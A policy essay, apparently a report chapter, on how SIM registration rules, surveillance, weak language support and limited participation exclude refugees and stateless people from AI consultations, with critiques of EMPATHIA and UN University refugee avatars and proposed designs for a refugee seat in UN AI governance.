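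The regulator suspended the rule after less than eight weeks. New Vision's *UCC suspends SIM card registration for refugees* (2019) reports that operators had to stop registering cards with any refugee document while officials worked out stricter checks against fraud. The Office of the Prime Minister protested that nobody had consulted it, according to Daily Monitor's *SIM card scam OPM protests ban on refugee IDs* (2019). Fraud is a legitimate concern, but the regulator could have checked suspicious registrations instead of stopping all registrations with refugee documents.

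Uganda later accepted refugee documents again. *UCC issues new guidelines for SIM card replacement and registration* (Matooke Republic, 2024) describes rules that let refugees and asylum-seekers use their cards to replace a lost SIM. If a machine cannot read their fingerprints, they need a letter from the Office of the Prime Minister. An organiser who relied on registered numbers would have had very different access to the same people in July, September and October 2019.

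### Bangladesh, from shutdown to legal SIM cards

In Bangladesh, buying a SIM card required a national identity card or a passport, which most Rohingya refugees did not have. Many used Bangladeshi or Myanmar SIM cards illegally. The government moved to stop this in September 2019, after a failed repatriation attempt, a large rally in the camps and the killing of a local politician. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh Internet Blackout Rohingya Refugees* (2019) describes how the regulator ordered operators to turn off 3G and 4G in the camps, first at night and then altogether. The regulator also told operators to stop selling SIM cards to Rohingya and to check the registration of every active connection in the area.

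The older 2G network still carried some calls and texts, but refugees could no longer send aid workers photographs of monsoon damage, so some repairs had to wait for a visit. The internet came back on 28 August 2020, according to UNHCR's *Operational Update* (2020), almost a year after the shutdown began. During that time, an online consultation could have reached the camps only through a few people with some other connection.

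A 2023 plan to give refugees legal SIM cards stalled until 10 November 2025, when the government began issuing them, according to Prothom Alo's *10,000 Rohingyas to receive SIM cards, 100 get them on first day* (2025). Operators verify each applicant by UNHCR registration number instead of a national identity card. Only adults qualify, and their phone numbers come from a separate series. The first 100 cards went to community leaders, including the president and executive committee members of the Rohingya camp council.

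The first phase was to cover 10,000 people, or about one adult in 50 if half of the million or so refugees are adults. UNHCR describes only a pilot that had begun in one camp by the end of 2025. The government has also said it will block all illegal SIM cards. If it does so before most adults can get a legal one, fewer Rohingya will be online than before the reform.

### The risk that comes with a legal card

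A mobile operator can link a registered phone number to a named person. It can see whom she calls and when, and can tell roughly where she is from the masts her phone connects to. Encryption normally hides what she writes on a website, but not that her phone connected to the site.

The Financial Express' *Bangladesh distributes SIM cards in Rohingya camps to curb ‘illegal use’* reports Bangladeshi project officials as saying that legal SIM cards will let security agencies monitor and verify information "more effectively". Rohingya Khobor's *Bangladesh to supply its national SIMs to refugees* describes an earlier proposal in which the number series would help operators identify refugees' cards quickly, and "geo fencing" would stop the cards from working outside the camps. It is unclear whether the cards issued since 2025 have that restriction. The telecoms regulator is also one of the seven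 state bodies that will have access to refugees' registration data.

Criminal groups in the camps use illegal cards, so the government has a real problem to solve. Refugees also benefit from legal cards. Syed Ullah, an organiser of the camp council, told The Financial Express that dealers in illegal cards had cheated many people. But his council depends on official approval, and refugees who have doubts about monitoring have less reason to share them with a newspaper.

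Monash Lens' *Rethinking digital humanitarianism* (2025) describes widespread fear among Rohingya that data collected to protect them could be used to watch them or force them back. The fear has some basis, because Bangladesh has previously shared names with Myanmar. A woman who shares this fear may skip a question about whether governments should use AI to check who can return, or give the answer she thinks officials want, and the organiser would then record her as a satisfied respondent.

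Other internet users can be a threat too. UNHCR's *Hate speech and misinformation are creating real-world harm for displaced people* (2026) warns of dehumanising posts about the Rohingya and deepfake videos of refugees, and says that women are disproportionately targeted. A public discussion forum would expose participants to such abuse, but a private questionnaire would not. UNHCR issued the warning on 7 July, the second day of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and called for refugee perspectives in international AI governance.

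### Rohingya and other languages with little text

A Rohingya refugee who gets online safely may still find that the system cannot process her language. Rohingya is mainly a spoken language, related to the Chittagonian that local Bangladeshis speak. Its speakers have written it in Arabic, Latin and Burmese letters and, since the 1980s, in its own script, Hanifi. Computers had no standard way to represent Hanifi until 2018. None of these writing systems has become universal, and many refugees cannot read any of them.

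This causes trouble for speech recognition, which learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Developers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words substituted, left out and wrongly inserted, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. If the software recognises every word in a ten-word sentence but spells two of them differently from the transcript, its error rate is 20 per cent. During training, inconsistent spellings also lead the model to match one sound to several different words.

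Translation software needs examples of the same sentence in two languages, and few exist for Rohingya. A model may substitute Bangla or Chittagonian, which are close enough to Rohingya to produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. General language models learn mostly from written text, and the text that exists in Rohingya is split between scripts, so a model that has seen a word in Latin letters may not recognise it in Hanifi script.

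Poor translation is also easy to overlook. FLORES-200, a translation test that Meta published in 2022, includes Sorani Kurdish but not Rohingya, so a developer who relied on it would not learn how well a model translates Rohingya. Models have improved a lot since then, and the best ones may now perform better than this history suggests. An organiser could find out by asking bilingual refugees to check the software's translations of 100 recorded answers before the consultation starts.

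CLEAR Global, a non-profit that grew out of Translators without Borders, compiled a glossary for aid workers in Bangladesh. It covers Rohingya, Chittagonian, Bangla, Burmese and English, and includes recordings for people who do not read. The glossary helps interpreters choose a familiar word for "consent", but it is far too small to train a speech model.

Much work remains on automatic transcription even for Sorani Kurdish, a language with newspapers, schools and official status in Iraq, and UNHCR is building its own model for it. Rohingya has no comparable body of writing to start from. UNHCR has a strong incentive to do this work because it estimates that automatic transcription in all languages could save up to 25,000 hours a year, or about one hour of the average three-hour refugee status interview.

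### How the losses multiply

Multiplying the shares of people who pass each step gives the share who get through all of them only if each share counts just the people who passed the earlier steps. In Rwanda, for example, multiplying the 77 per cent with coverage at home by the 58 per cent with a smartphone gives 45 per cent, but 75 per cent of refugees said they used the internet. People borrow phones and walk to find a signal, and smartphone owners are probably more likely to live where there is coverage.

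The calculation below for 1,000 refugees in Ethiopia therefore starts with internet use, which already reflects signal, devices and the cost of at least some data. The two measured shares come from UNHCR's 2025 survey. The second is for phone owners, so it is only approximate here. The other four shares are illustrative because no figures exist for them.

| Step | Share who pass | People left of 1,000 |
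|---|---|---|
| Uses the internet | 54% (measured) | 540 |
| Has enough data to finish the consultation | 80% (illustrative) | 432 |
| Has a SIM card in their own name | 62% (measured) | 268 |
| Has an account that passes verification | 80% (illustrative) | 214 |
| Speaks a language the system handles well | 70% (illustrative) | 150 |
| Feels safe enough to answer frankly | 70% (illustrative) | 105 |

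Each step excludes fewer than half of the people who reach it, but only about one in ten completes them all. The result depends heavily on the four illustrative shares, which are guesses. If all four were 90 per cent, 220 people would remain, and if all four were 50 per cent, 21 would.

For their Ethiopian neighbours, the two measured shares are 53 and 69 per cent. With the same illustrative shares for the other steps, 115 of 1,000 neighbours would get through, hardly more than among the refugees. But if 95 per cent of neighbours passed each of the last three steps, 251 would. The gap between refugees and hosts may therefore depend mainly on verification, language and safety, which connectivity surveys barely measure.

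Requiring a legally registered phone number could exclude almost all Rohingya adults in Bangladesh from a consultation. Under the first phase of the country's SIM card scheme, only about 20 of every 1,000 could take part, even if everyone with a card passed all the other steps.

An organiser can remove some of these losses cheaply. Letting people answer on any phone, without requiring a SIM card in their own name, would raise the Ethiopian total from 105 to 169. Paying for data and accepting voice messages, with human interpreters to check them, would help further. Interviewers who met the same 1,000 people in person, with good interpreters, would lose people only at the safety step. Under the same assumption about fear, they could get frank answers from 700, but they would have to travel to 15 camps and settlements.

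## Does taking part in the design of humanitarian technology give refugees power?

An aid agency that interviews refugees in every camp still decides what to do with their answers. Advocates of participatory design want to change that by involving the people who will use a system, or live with its results, in designing it. The approach began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions worked with researchers on the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories. Those workers could strike if an employer ignored them. Refugees who help design an agency's chatbot have no comparable way to put pressure on the agency, and many depend on it for food.

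### Degrees of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public participation in urban renewal, described participation as a ladder of eight rungs. Officials only pretend to involve people on the bottom two, which she called manipulation and therapy. The table applies the other six to an imaginary AI assistant that answers questions about food aid in a camp, and adds a position below the ladder for people who only supply data.

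| Position | What refugees can do | The food-aid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Nothing | Developers train it on old complaints |
| Informing | Learn what others have decided | Posters explain how to use it |
| Consultation | Give an opinion | A focus group tries a prototype |
| Placation | Advise, through a few chosen people | Two refugees join a committee that managers can overrule |
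| Partnership | Share decisions under agreed rules | Refugees and managers must both approve changes |
| Delegated power | Decide some matters, or veto them | A refugee committee can switch it off |
| Citizen control | Run the project | A refugee-led organisation owns it and hires the developers |

Arnstein thought that people have real power only from the partnership rung of her ladder upwards. Higher rungs aren't always better for everyone, since many refugees would rather spend their time earning money than running a chatbot. But the ladder helps distinguish between kinds of "participation", which can mean anything from joining a focus group to holding a veto. Asking who chose a project's aim, who could stop it and who kept the data helps show how much power refugees had.

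### The argument about technocolonialism

Mirca Madianou, a professor at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that new technology in humanitarian aid often leaves refugees with less power. She coined the term "technocolonialism" for this in 2019 (Forced Migration Review) and later wrote a book with that title. York's (2026) review traces the book's origins to Madianou's fieldwork in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013.

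She argues that although formal colonial rule has mostly ended, institutions in rich countries still control much of the money for aid, and people in former colonies still receive it on terms that others set. In her view, technology tends to reinforce this unequal relationship.

One reason is that aid agencies compete for money. Donors want proof of results, and digital systems produce numbers cheaply. Madianou describes an app that collected comments on aid from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Its website listed three objectives: tracking outputs, monitoring projects, and sharing results with colleagues, governments and donors. It did not list answering the refugees. The agency could use the refugees' comments to justify its funding. Madianou calls this extraction and compares it to colonial powers taking minerals and labour.

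Companies can also extract value from refugees through experiments. A start-up that tries an unproven product in a camp gains experience, publicity and perhaps a new market, while refugees bear most of the harm if it fails. The World Food Programme's innovation unit has offered start-ups $50,000 to $100,000 to test ideas in developing countries. One aid worker told Madianou that agencies do things in Africa that would get them arrested in Europe.

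Biometric registration makes aid depend on a scan of a person's fingerprints or eyes. The agency holds the record, and a host government may want a copy, as Bangladesh did. Agencies often cite an emergency to justify these systems, but the systems stay in use long after it has passed.

In principle, refugees can refuse biometric scans. Bot Populi's *Reading Technocolonialism* notes that Madianou examines a supermarket in Jordan's Za'atari camp where refugees receive food aid through a biometric system. Someone who has to scan her iris to buy food can hardly consent freely. Science for the People's *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency*, an article in a campaigning magazine, quotes a refugee as saying, "You do as you are told." An agency could test whether consent is real by offering a card and PIN for the same food and counting how many people still choose the scan.

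### Fraud, speed and scarce money

Aid agencies have serious answers to this. UNHCR registers about 100,000 refugees a month, and a family that registers twice takes aid that another family needs. The agency expects AI assistants to save its staff 10 to 30 per cent of their time, depending on the task. It also wants forecasts of displacement so that it can store supplies near a crisis before people arrive. In a July 2026 UNHCR statement, the agency's head of innovation, Hovig Etyemezian, argued that it had to work more cleverly because it had less money while the number of displaced people was close to a record high. He added that innovating with AI meant knowing when not to use it.

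These reasons justify checking for fraud and saving staff time, but not letting the agency alone choose the method. Honest refugees lose food to fraud too, so a refugee committee might well accept iris scans and insist only that no government receive the data. Consultation could also prevent some harms with little effort. Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Digital Humanitarianism in Rohingya Refugee Camps* reports that staff asked Rohingya women to remove their headscarves during registration, a problem that any group of Rohingya women could have predicted.

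Other scholars' work suggests that Madianou's account is too general. *The Double Edge Sword of Humanitarian Technologies* (2023), a working paper on the same registration system, describes control, surveillance and protection as intertwined. York admires Madianou's book, but thinks it concentrates on how domination reproduces itself and pays too little attention to alternatives that refugees create.

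The criticism is partly fair. A tool that predicts when a clinic in Tanzania will run out of medicine has little in common with a compulsory iris scan, even if an outside agency introduced both. But Madianou accepts that some innovations are worse than others. In *Contesting Technocolonialism?* (2022), she studied how people resist data collection in aid in everyday ways, such as ignoring a system or finding a way around it. In a more recent talk, *Resisting Technocolonialism*, she turned to participatory research, which the people affected help to carry out, as a possible remedy. So she objects less to the technology than to who controls it, and participatory design ought to help if it gives refugees any control.

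### Consultation without authority

Researchers who study AI more broadly doubt that taking part in design usually gives people power. In 2022, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation washing", in which designers benefit at participants' expense and use the participation to make undemocratic decisions look agreed upon. The same year, Abeba Birhane and colleagues proposed judging projects by whether they give participants power as well as whether they improve the product.

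In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) looked at how 37 AI projects recruited participants. Researchers usually did the recruiting, most often choosing people who would use the system or label its data. Participation was most common when a project was building a dataset or when the system was already in use, so few of these participants can have had much say in whether to build the system. Some projects left out people who were hard to involve, such as the patients affected by a tool for hospital staff. Many projects didn't record enough detail for anyone to repeat or check their methods.

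Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, four of whom had worked on humanitarian AI, and found that results depended heavily on the relationships between researchers and community groups. They interviewed no community members, so the evidence comes only from the people who do the recruiting. It still suggests a particular problem for stateless people, because a researcher who recruits through organisations she already knows will probably find a refugee association before she finds a stateless family that has never moved.

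Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a public record that links each contribution to the changes it led to. Suppose stateless women report that an assistant keeps telling them to contact "their embassy". Developers would turn the complaint into test questions, record the correction, and rerun them on every later version. The women would earn credits for as long as the test remained useful. Community representatives could hold vouchers that let them restrict or pause a feature, which would put them near the top of Arnstein's ladder of participation.

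The proposal deals with a real weakness, because a new model can easily undo a correction that refugees won years earlier. But Mushkani developed it from documents about four urban planning projects and has checked only that the record's format works. The vouchers would also apply only where an organisation had agreed to honour them, so an agency that doesn't want refugees to be able to pause its assistant could decline to issue any.

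### Who controls the assistants?

UNHCR has promised more than most developers have. In its 2025 plan, the agency says displaced and stateless communities will co-design its AI projects, and it commits to "shifting power dynamics". One project is Help.AI, an assistant on UNHCR's help websites that would answer questions about rights and services in many languages, with speech for people who cannot read. Another is the assistant in its Digital Gateway portal.

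UNHCR chose the aim of both assistants. Its plan lists several internal bodies that oversee AI, including a governance board, a working group and a panel of senior managers and technical experts, but mentions no displaced or stateless members. UNHCR also operates the systems and holds the registration data. Refugees may still improve the assistants a great deal by testing them early, but the plan suggests their role would fall somewhere between consultation and partnership, with no power to stop a launch. UNHCR could show that co-design gives refugees more power than this by publishing a case in which it dropped a project because refugees objected.

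The International Rescue Committee, an aid charity, runs Signpost, which answers displaced people's questions through websites and messaging apps. In 2024 it began testing Signpost AI, which drafts replies for human moderators to check. A moderator who catches a wrong answer about an asylum deadline may save someone's case. But moderators work for the project, even when they have been refugees themselves. Their checks give users no say in whether the charity should use AI or which questions the assistant should refuse.

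Projects in which refugees control the AI are harder to find. UNHCR promises to encourage AI development led by refugees, but it named no refugee-owned system in its 2025 plan or its July 2026 statement. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is a better example of community control, though it does not involve refugees. It built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that its community supplied. As the community's own institution, it chose the aim, could have stopped the work and kept control of the recordings. But it also had secure legal status and its own staff, which a Rohingya group in Bangladesh would lack.

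### EMPATHIA and the 6,359 profiles

Refugees were only a source of data for *EMPATHIA*, a system that Barhdadi, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) designed to recommend which country a refugee should resettle in. They objected that existing algorithms look mainly at a person's chances of finding a job. They tested their system on survey records of 6,359 people aged 15 or over from Kakuma, a camp in Kenya.

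Three AI agents, called emotional, cultural and ethical, each score a person's prospects in the United States, Canada, Germany, Sweden and Australia from 1 to 10. A second model checks each score and can send it back for up to three rounds. The system then takes a weighted average of the scores, with a weight of 0.4 for cultural and 0.3 for each of the other two, and recommends the country with the highest result.

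The researchers chose these weights because they thought language, religion and contact with people from the same background mattered most in daily life. That is a reasonable view, but a refugee could reasonably disagree. Suppose a woman's scores are as follows:

| | Cultural | Emotional | Ethical | Total with EMPATHIA's weights | Total if emotional counts for 40% and cultural for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
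| Country A | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Country B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

EMPATHIA would recommend Country A. The same scores would favour Country B if the woman cared more about mental health care than about living near people from home, and she could quickly have told an interviewer which mattered more to her.

Barhdadi and colleagues report that the checking model ended up accepting the first model's work in 87.4 per cent of cases, which they call "validation convergence". Human experts agreed with the scores 87 to 92 per cent of the time on a sample of 500. Neither figure measures whether refugees would have agreed or would have done well in the recommended country. The detailed results cover only 5,117 people, and the paper doesn't account for the other 1,242.

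The records were also thin. The 23 facts consistently available included age, education, languages and disability, but not trauma or religion, so the system had to infer much of a person's emotional state. One profile describes a South Sudanese woman with 12 dependants. The emotional agent assessed them as a source of stress but also as "powerful motivation for economic integration", though she might have described them differently.

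The paper does not describe refugees helping to choose the aim, the weights or the measures of success. It lists "broader refugee community voices" under future work and leaves final decisions to practitioners. Publishing the weights was a good decision because outsiders can at least challenge them. A resettlement officer could go further and let each refugee set their own weights.

### The UN University's AI refugee

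In 2025 researchers at the United Nations University's policy centre in New York created "Amina", an AI avatar of a middle-aged refugee woman in Metche, a camp in eastern Chad for people who fled Darfur. They also created "Abdalla", an avatar of a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that many of the camp's residents fled. According to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025), the idea came out of a class on AI and conflict prevention that Eduardo Albrecht taught at Columbia University.

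*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) explains why an avatar might be useful. Surveys are slow and sometimes dangerous, interpreters are often untrained, and people may tell an aid worker whatever they think will bring help. An avatar could give aid workers quick answers about refugees' needs, or help them make a case to donors. Diplomats could practise negotiating with Abdalla before meeting a real commander.

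The researchers used an AI agent to collect dozens of reports and surveys on each group, along with local news, folklore, religious texts and social media posts. When someone asks a question, the system finds relevant passages in this collection, and a language model turns them into a spoken reply. To test the avatar Amina, the team asked it 20 questions from four surveys they had kept out of the collection. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among the people surveyed, and 16 did.

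That 80 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Twelve of the 20 questions were yes-or-no, and for ten of those the most common answer was yes. Someone who always said yes would have scored ten out of 12, while the avatar scored eight. The avatar answered yes to both questions where most people had said no. One asked whether the respondent had received an education, and 77 per cent of women had not, so an agency that trusted the avatar might have printed leaflets for women who could not read them.

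Albrecht marked the avatar's answers to the other eight questions correct. One of these answers named three of the four listed dangers and got the mark because it included the most common one. Albrecht warns that the sample was small and that the avatar may answer differently each time. Better models could raise the score, but one character giving the majority's answer would still fail to represent everyone else. In the surveys, for example, 58 per cent of people had borrowed money, and the avatar's "yes" leaves out the 42 per cent who had not.

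The team also had the avatars talk to each other. Abdalla's replies endorsed education and safe spaces for women, and one of Amina's called it "encouraging to see someone in his position advocating for these changes". Albrecht saw surprising points of agreement in the exchange. Most refugees in Metche are Masalit who fled the war in Darfur, where Human Rights Watch and others have accused Abdalla's force of crimes against humanity. Probably few of them would be so polite. Nobody compared Abdalla's replies with those of a real commander, so a diplomat who practised with the avatar might learn to expect far too much goodwill.

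### What the workshop objected to

The team presented the avatars at a workshop on 15 May 2025. UNU's *AI agents in humanitarian action* lists six speakers from UN bodies, the US Army War College, Meta and humanitarian work, and describes none of them as a refugee. Aid organisations and refugee support groups were in the audience, and many of their reactions were negative, according to 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*.

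*The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports participants' objections to AI avatars of refugees. One asked what the point of an artificial refugee was when millions of actual refugees "can tell their stories as real human beings". Others feared that the avatars would reinforce staff's biases or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Some thought the avatars could help aid workers notice their own assumptions before meeting real people.

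Albrecht replied that the avatars were meant to start a discussion, not to replace anyone. He argued that if humanitarian organisations waited, companies would develop such tools without them and the chance to set limits might pass. This is a good point. He also thinks a simulated survey may be better than nothing during an epidemic or in a war zone. He published his critics' strongest lines himself.

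The defence doesn't explain why refugees had such a small part in the experiment. Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve an avatar like Amina, with real authority to change it. But his paper reports no such approval and names no refugee-led organisation in its acknowledgements, though the avatars were already on a public website. It would have been fitting to let some refugees decide whether to go ahead, since the discussion was about who may speak for them.

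### AI proxies in UN meetings

Nine days before the workshop, Albrecht had made a bolder proposal in *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025), where he called it a promising solution to let AI systems represent groups that UN forums seldom hear, so that these groups could "participate" through them. For instance, an avatar of a displaced family could respond to a draft policy during the meeting. Albrecht added that proxies should supplement human participation rather than replace it, that communities should be able to opt out, and that people should own and adjust their digital counterparts. He also acknowledged that participation is a right in itself.

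The case for a proxy is strongest for people who cannot attend or answer, such as future generations. It is weak for refugees in Chad because interviewers can ask them directly, as they did for the four surveys that Albrecht used to test Amina. None of the 20 questions was about what an AI system should be allowed to do, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the avatar could speak for refugees at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

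A more accurate avatar would not solve the problem of authority either. If a model could predict exactly how an Estonian citizen would vote, Estonia would still have to let her vote. A refugee at a meeting can bargain, change her mind after hearing a new argument, or walk out and tell journalists why. An avatar's operator controls whether it does any of these things, and a government that found refugees troublesome might prefer the avatar for that reason.

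Under Albrecht's condition about ownership, the same technology could be put to much better use. A woman in Metche could record a statement in Masalit, have an AI agent translate it and answer routine questions from her notes, and correct or withdraw the statement whenever she liked. The agent would then act on her behalf, and delegates at the meeting could send questions back to her.

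## What could a seat for displaced and stateless people look like?

If a woman in Metche sent a statement to a UN meeting, delegates could read it or ignore it. A seat would give people like her a place protected by a rule, so that organisers could not leave them out the next time. It could be a chair in a conference hall, a share of the places in a citizens' assembly, or a separate survey that a company must run before it changes its rules. How much a seat would achieve depends partly on the numbers involved.

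### The arithmetic of influence

Suppose a company asks a perfectly representative sample of humanity whether its AI assistant should help people prepare asylum claims, and 90 per cent of displaced people say yes, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. Including a group changes the overall result by the group's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its support and everyone else's. Displaced people are 1.4 per cent of humanity, so including them adds 0.014 × 40, or about 0.6 percentage points, and the company would report 50.6 per cent support instead of 50.

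If displaced people's answers differed from everyone else's by 40 points, including them would move a worldwide survey result by about 0.6 points. A sample of 1,000 is too small to detect that shift, because its margin of error is about 3 points either way. The company would need about 27,000 respondents to reduce the margin to 0.6. For stateless people, the same gap would move the result by 0.02 points based on the reported population figures, or 0.07 if there are 15 million of them. In a worldwide vote, displaced people would change the outcome only if everyone else were almost evenly split.

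A separate sample of displaced people would show what they think. To estimate a percentage to within *e* with 95 per cent confidence, a simple random sample needs at most 1.96² × 0.25 / *e*² people, which is 385 for a margin of 5 points. People in the same camp may answer alike, so a real survey might need twice as many.

However, measuring a view accurately doesn't give it more weight. If the company added those 385 people to 1,000 others, they would give 28 per cent of the answers. A careful statistician would then weight their answers back down to 1.4 per cent, and the total would again be 50.6.

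One way to give displaced people more influence is to give their answers more weight on the issues that affect them most. Suppose 85 per cent of displaced people support a rule, and 45 per cent of everyone else does. Each displaced person's answer would have to count about ten times as much as anyone else's to bring total support to 50 per cent. If the figures were 70 and 30 per cent, it would have to count almost 70 times as much. A weight of ten might be defensible for a rule on asylum advice but not for one on homework, and people would argue about every rule in between.

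A duty to give reasons, like the one in the Jakarta Declaration, does not depend on numbers. The company could still refuse to help with asylum claims, but it would have to publish its reasons. If it said it feared giving bad legal advice, refugees could reply with evidence about the advice they get now. The duty is weaker against a decision-maker who doesn't mind looking unreasonable.

Protected rights keep some questions from being decided by majority preference. For example, a company could promise that its assistant will never help anyone identify an asylum-seeker who has spoken anonymously, even if 99 per cent of users want it to. This is the strongest protection, but a company that wrote such a rule without asking refugees might protect the wrong thing.

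A duty to give reasons seems best for most AI rules, with protected rights for the few where someone could lose their freedom or life because of a mistake. Extra weight makes more sense in a small body, where members can also persuade one another.

### The proposed citizens' track

The citizens' track is a published proposal to connect public discussions of AI with the meetings where governments talk about it. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, called for a permanent way to bring public voices into the Global Dialogue. They suggested, for example, local discussions that feed into the meeting, or citizen rapporteurs who sit in on officials' discussions. A white paper followed on 6 July 2026, the day the Dialogue opened. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), its authors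 came from the university, the campaign group Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Iswe Foundation.

The proposal relies on "docking points", places in an official process for the results of public discussions. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives as examples contributions to the agenda beforehand and slots during the meeting. The track would also record how people's views shaped the discussion and report back to them. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes three formats: short community conversations, longer community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies.

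Such discussions can influence policy. In 2025 the UK's education department commissioned a project that gave teachers a toolkit for classroom discussions of generative AI. More than 1,000 students gave their views in six weeks, and Davies reports that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. But the department had asked for the students' views, and an asylum ministry may be less willing to listen.

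Refugees have had little place in these plans. Davies's list of missing voices includes young and older people, Indigenous communities, data-labelling workers and women-led businesses, but not displaced or stateless people. According to Connected by Data, some participants at an early planning workshop objected that the word "citizen" can exclude immigrants and refugees. Who is eligible matters more than the name, however. *Global Citizens' Assemblies* (Bummel, Curato and colleagues, 2025) mentions residents and affected populations alongside citizens, so an organiser who followed its wording could invite stateless people.

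The shorter formats would suit refugee camps. Davies asks funders to pay local organisations to reach people who are not online, so a refugee-led group in Kakuma could hold a community conversation and send the results to the Dialogue without anyone needing a passport. The plan was for hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next Dialogue, but on 31 July Connected by Data (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget. Davies and Colom think AI companies could help pay, but warn that this risks co-option.

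DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, prefers local and regional assemblies because, it argues, no global authority has the power to enforce what a global assembly recommends. This argument is strong for asylum software, because national ministries choose it. An assembly attached to a ministry could get an answer from someone able to change the software. The argument is weaker for a company that writes one set of rules for users everywhere.

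### Six ways to provide a seat

Some governments already take refugee advisers to meetings about refugees. The other five designs in the table adapt existing practices and are not published proposals for a refugee seat on AI. The costs are rough guesses that assume $5,000 per traveller, $50 per hour of someone's time and $100 per interview, and they leave out interpreters.

| Design | Who would choose the members | What they could do | Rough cost | Who could block it |
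|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by group attestation | Organisations that vouch for them | Take part on the same terms as others | $10,000 for 100 applications | The UN secretariat, or the host country through visas |
| Refugee adviser in a national delegation | The government, preferably from a standing advisory body | Help write the country's position | $5,000 per meeting | That government, or the host country through visas |
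| Reserved delegation of 12 at the Global Dialogue | Organisations led by displaced and stateless people | Speak, comment on drafts and receive replies, without a vote | $60,000 per meeting | UN member states, or the host country through visas |
| Standing advisory body of 18 | The same organisations, after an open call | See plans early, publish advice and receive written reasons | $67,500 a year | The institution that hosts or funds it |
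| Ten of 100 places in a citizens' assembly | A separate lottery | Question experts and vote on recommendations | $34,000 per assembly | The organiser, its funders or a host state |
| Separate sample of 385 in a company consultation | A research organisation, by random selection | Answer questions | $38,500 per survey | The company, or a host state that controls access to camps |

Choosing among the possible forms for the seat involves some guesswork. The Migration Policy Institute's *Building Meaningful Refugee Participation into Protection Policymaking* (2023) noted a general lack of concrete evidence on refugee participation.

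Group attestation would help people who cannot produce the passport or national identity card that the Dialogue required in 2026. Two recognised organisations could sign a statement, with a photograph, confirming that they know the applicant by the name given, so the UN would still know who was entering the building. A camp leader might refuse to vouch for a critic, so applicants should be able to choose any two organisations from a long list. Attestation would not get anyone a visa, so the UN would also need to let people take part online.

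An adviser in a national delegation is the quickest option because a government can appoint one without asking other states. *Meaningful Refugee Participation* (Milner, Alio and Gardi, 2022) reports that Germany and the United States did so in 2021 and said they were copying Canada. A government can drop its adviser just as easily, and the United States had none at the 2025 review.

R-SEAT recommends that governments choose advisers openly from a national advisory body, which can keep working between meetings. Sumic, a former adviser whose advice Carleton University published, wanted governments to brief advisers early and let them help write national statements. An adviser who helps write these statements could influence a text that only governments can agree on. But she would be working for one government and might have to keep quiet about its asylum software.

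A reserved delegation would be more independent. Connected by Data's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) made the related proposal that citizens affected by AI have a visible presence at the meeting. It cited a small panel, chosen by lottery, that followed the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. A duty to consult, modelled on the Arctic Council's, could require the co-chairs to hear a delegation of displaced and stateless people before they settle the agenda or a text.

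Giving refugees, internally displaced people and stateless people four places each would be better than allocating places by population, because the three groups have different problems and the delegation would have no votes to divide.

Delegates would also need preparation and interpreters. Before the 2025 refugee review, R-SEAT helped run six weeks of training in four languages. Of the 52 people who answered a survey afterwards, 71 per cent felt better prepared, and the rest still did not feel fully prepared. One participant spent much of the event accompanying a Spanish-speaking colleague because the interpretation did not cover conversations between sessions. Writing about the AI Dialogue, Mosquera (2026) argues in *Participation Doesn’t End When the Room Closes* that participation starts long before a meeting and has to continue after it.

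A permanent right to a delegation would probably need a General Assembly resolution. States adopted the Dialogue's founding resolution by consensus, and if they insisted on consensus again, one hostile government could hold up the change. The co-chairs could more easily set aside speaking slots for a single meeting, but time is short. The United Nations appointed the new co-chairs only on 16 October 2026, and R-SEAT recommends inviting refugee delegates six months ahead, which for a meeting on 3 May 2027 meant early November.

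A standing advisory body could follow decisions for longer than a delegation, but it might have no more influence. According to R-SEAT, 27 of the 47 multi-stakeholder pledges on refugees now involve people with experience of displacement, some through advisory groups. Yet the 166 people who attended UNHCR's follow-up sessions in early 2026 consistently saw a gap between taking part and having influence. The body would therefore need the right to receive written replies by a deadline, and several years of funding in advance so that its host could not close it after an unwelcome report.

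The host could also give such a body real power over one system. Mushkani suggests that public bodies could write participants' rights into their procurement requirements. For example, a ministry buying an asylum tool could require the supplier to suspend any feature in which a refugee panel reports a serious error until that feature is retested. The panel would have no say over the ministry's asylum policy, which should make the idea easier to accept.

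Without reserved places, an assembly of 100 people drawn at random from the world's population would have a 24 per cent chance of including no displaced people and, on the reported figures, a 95 per cent chance of including no stateless people. The odds are probably worse in practice, because Bummel and colleagues explain that organisers often draw names from population registers or dial random phone numbers. UNHCR could hold a separate draw from its own records and send the invitations itself, so that the organisers never saw the list. Stateless people who have never moved are often missing from those records, and finding them would mean working through local organisations and giving up a truly random draw.

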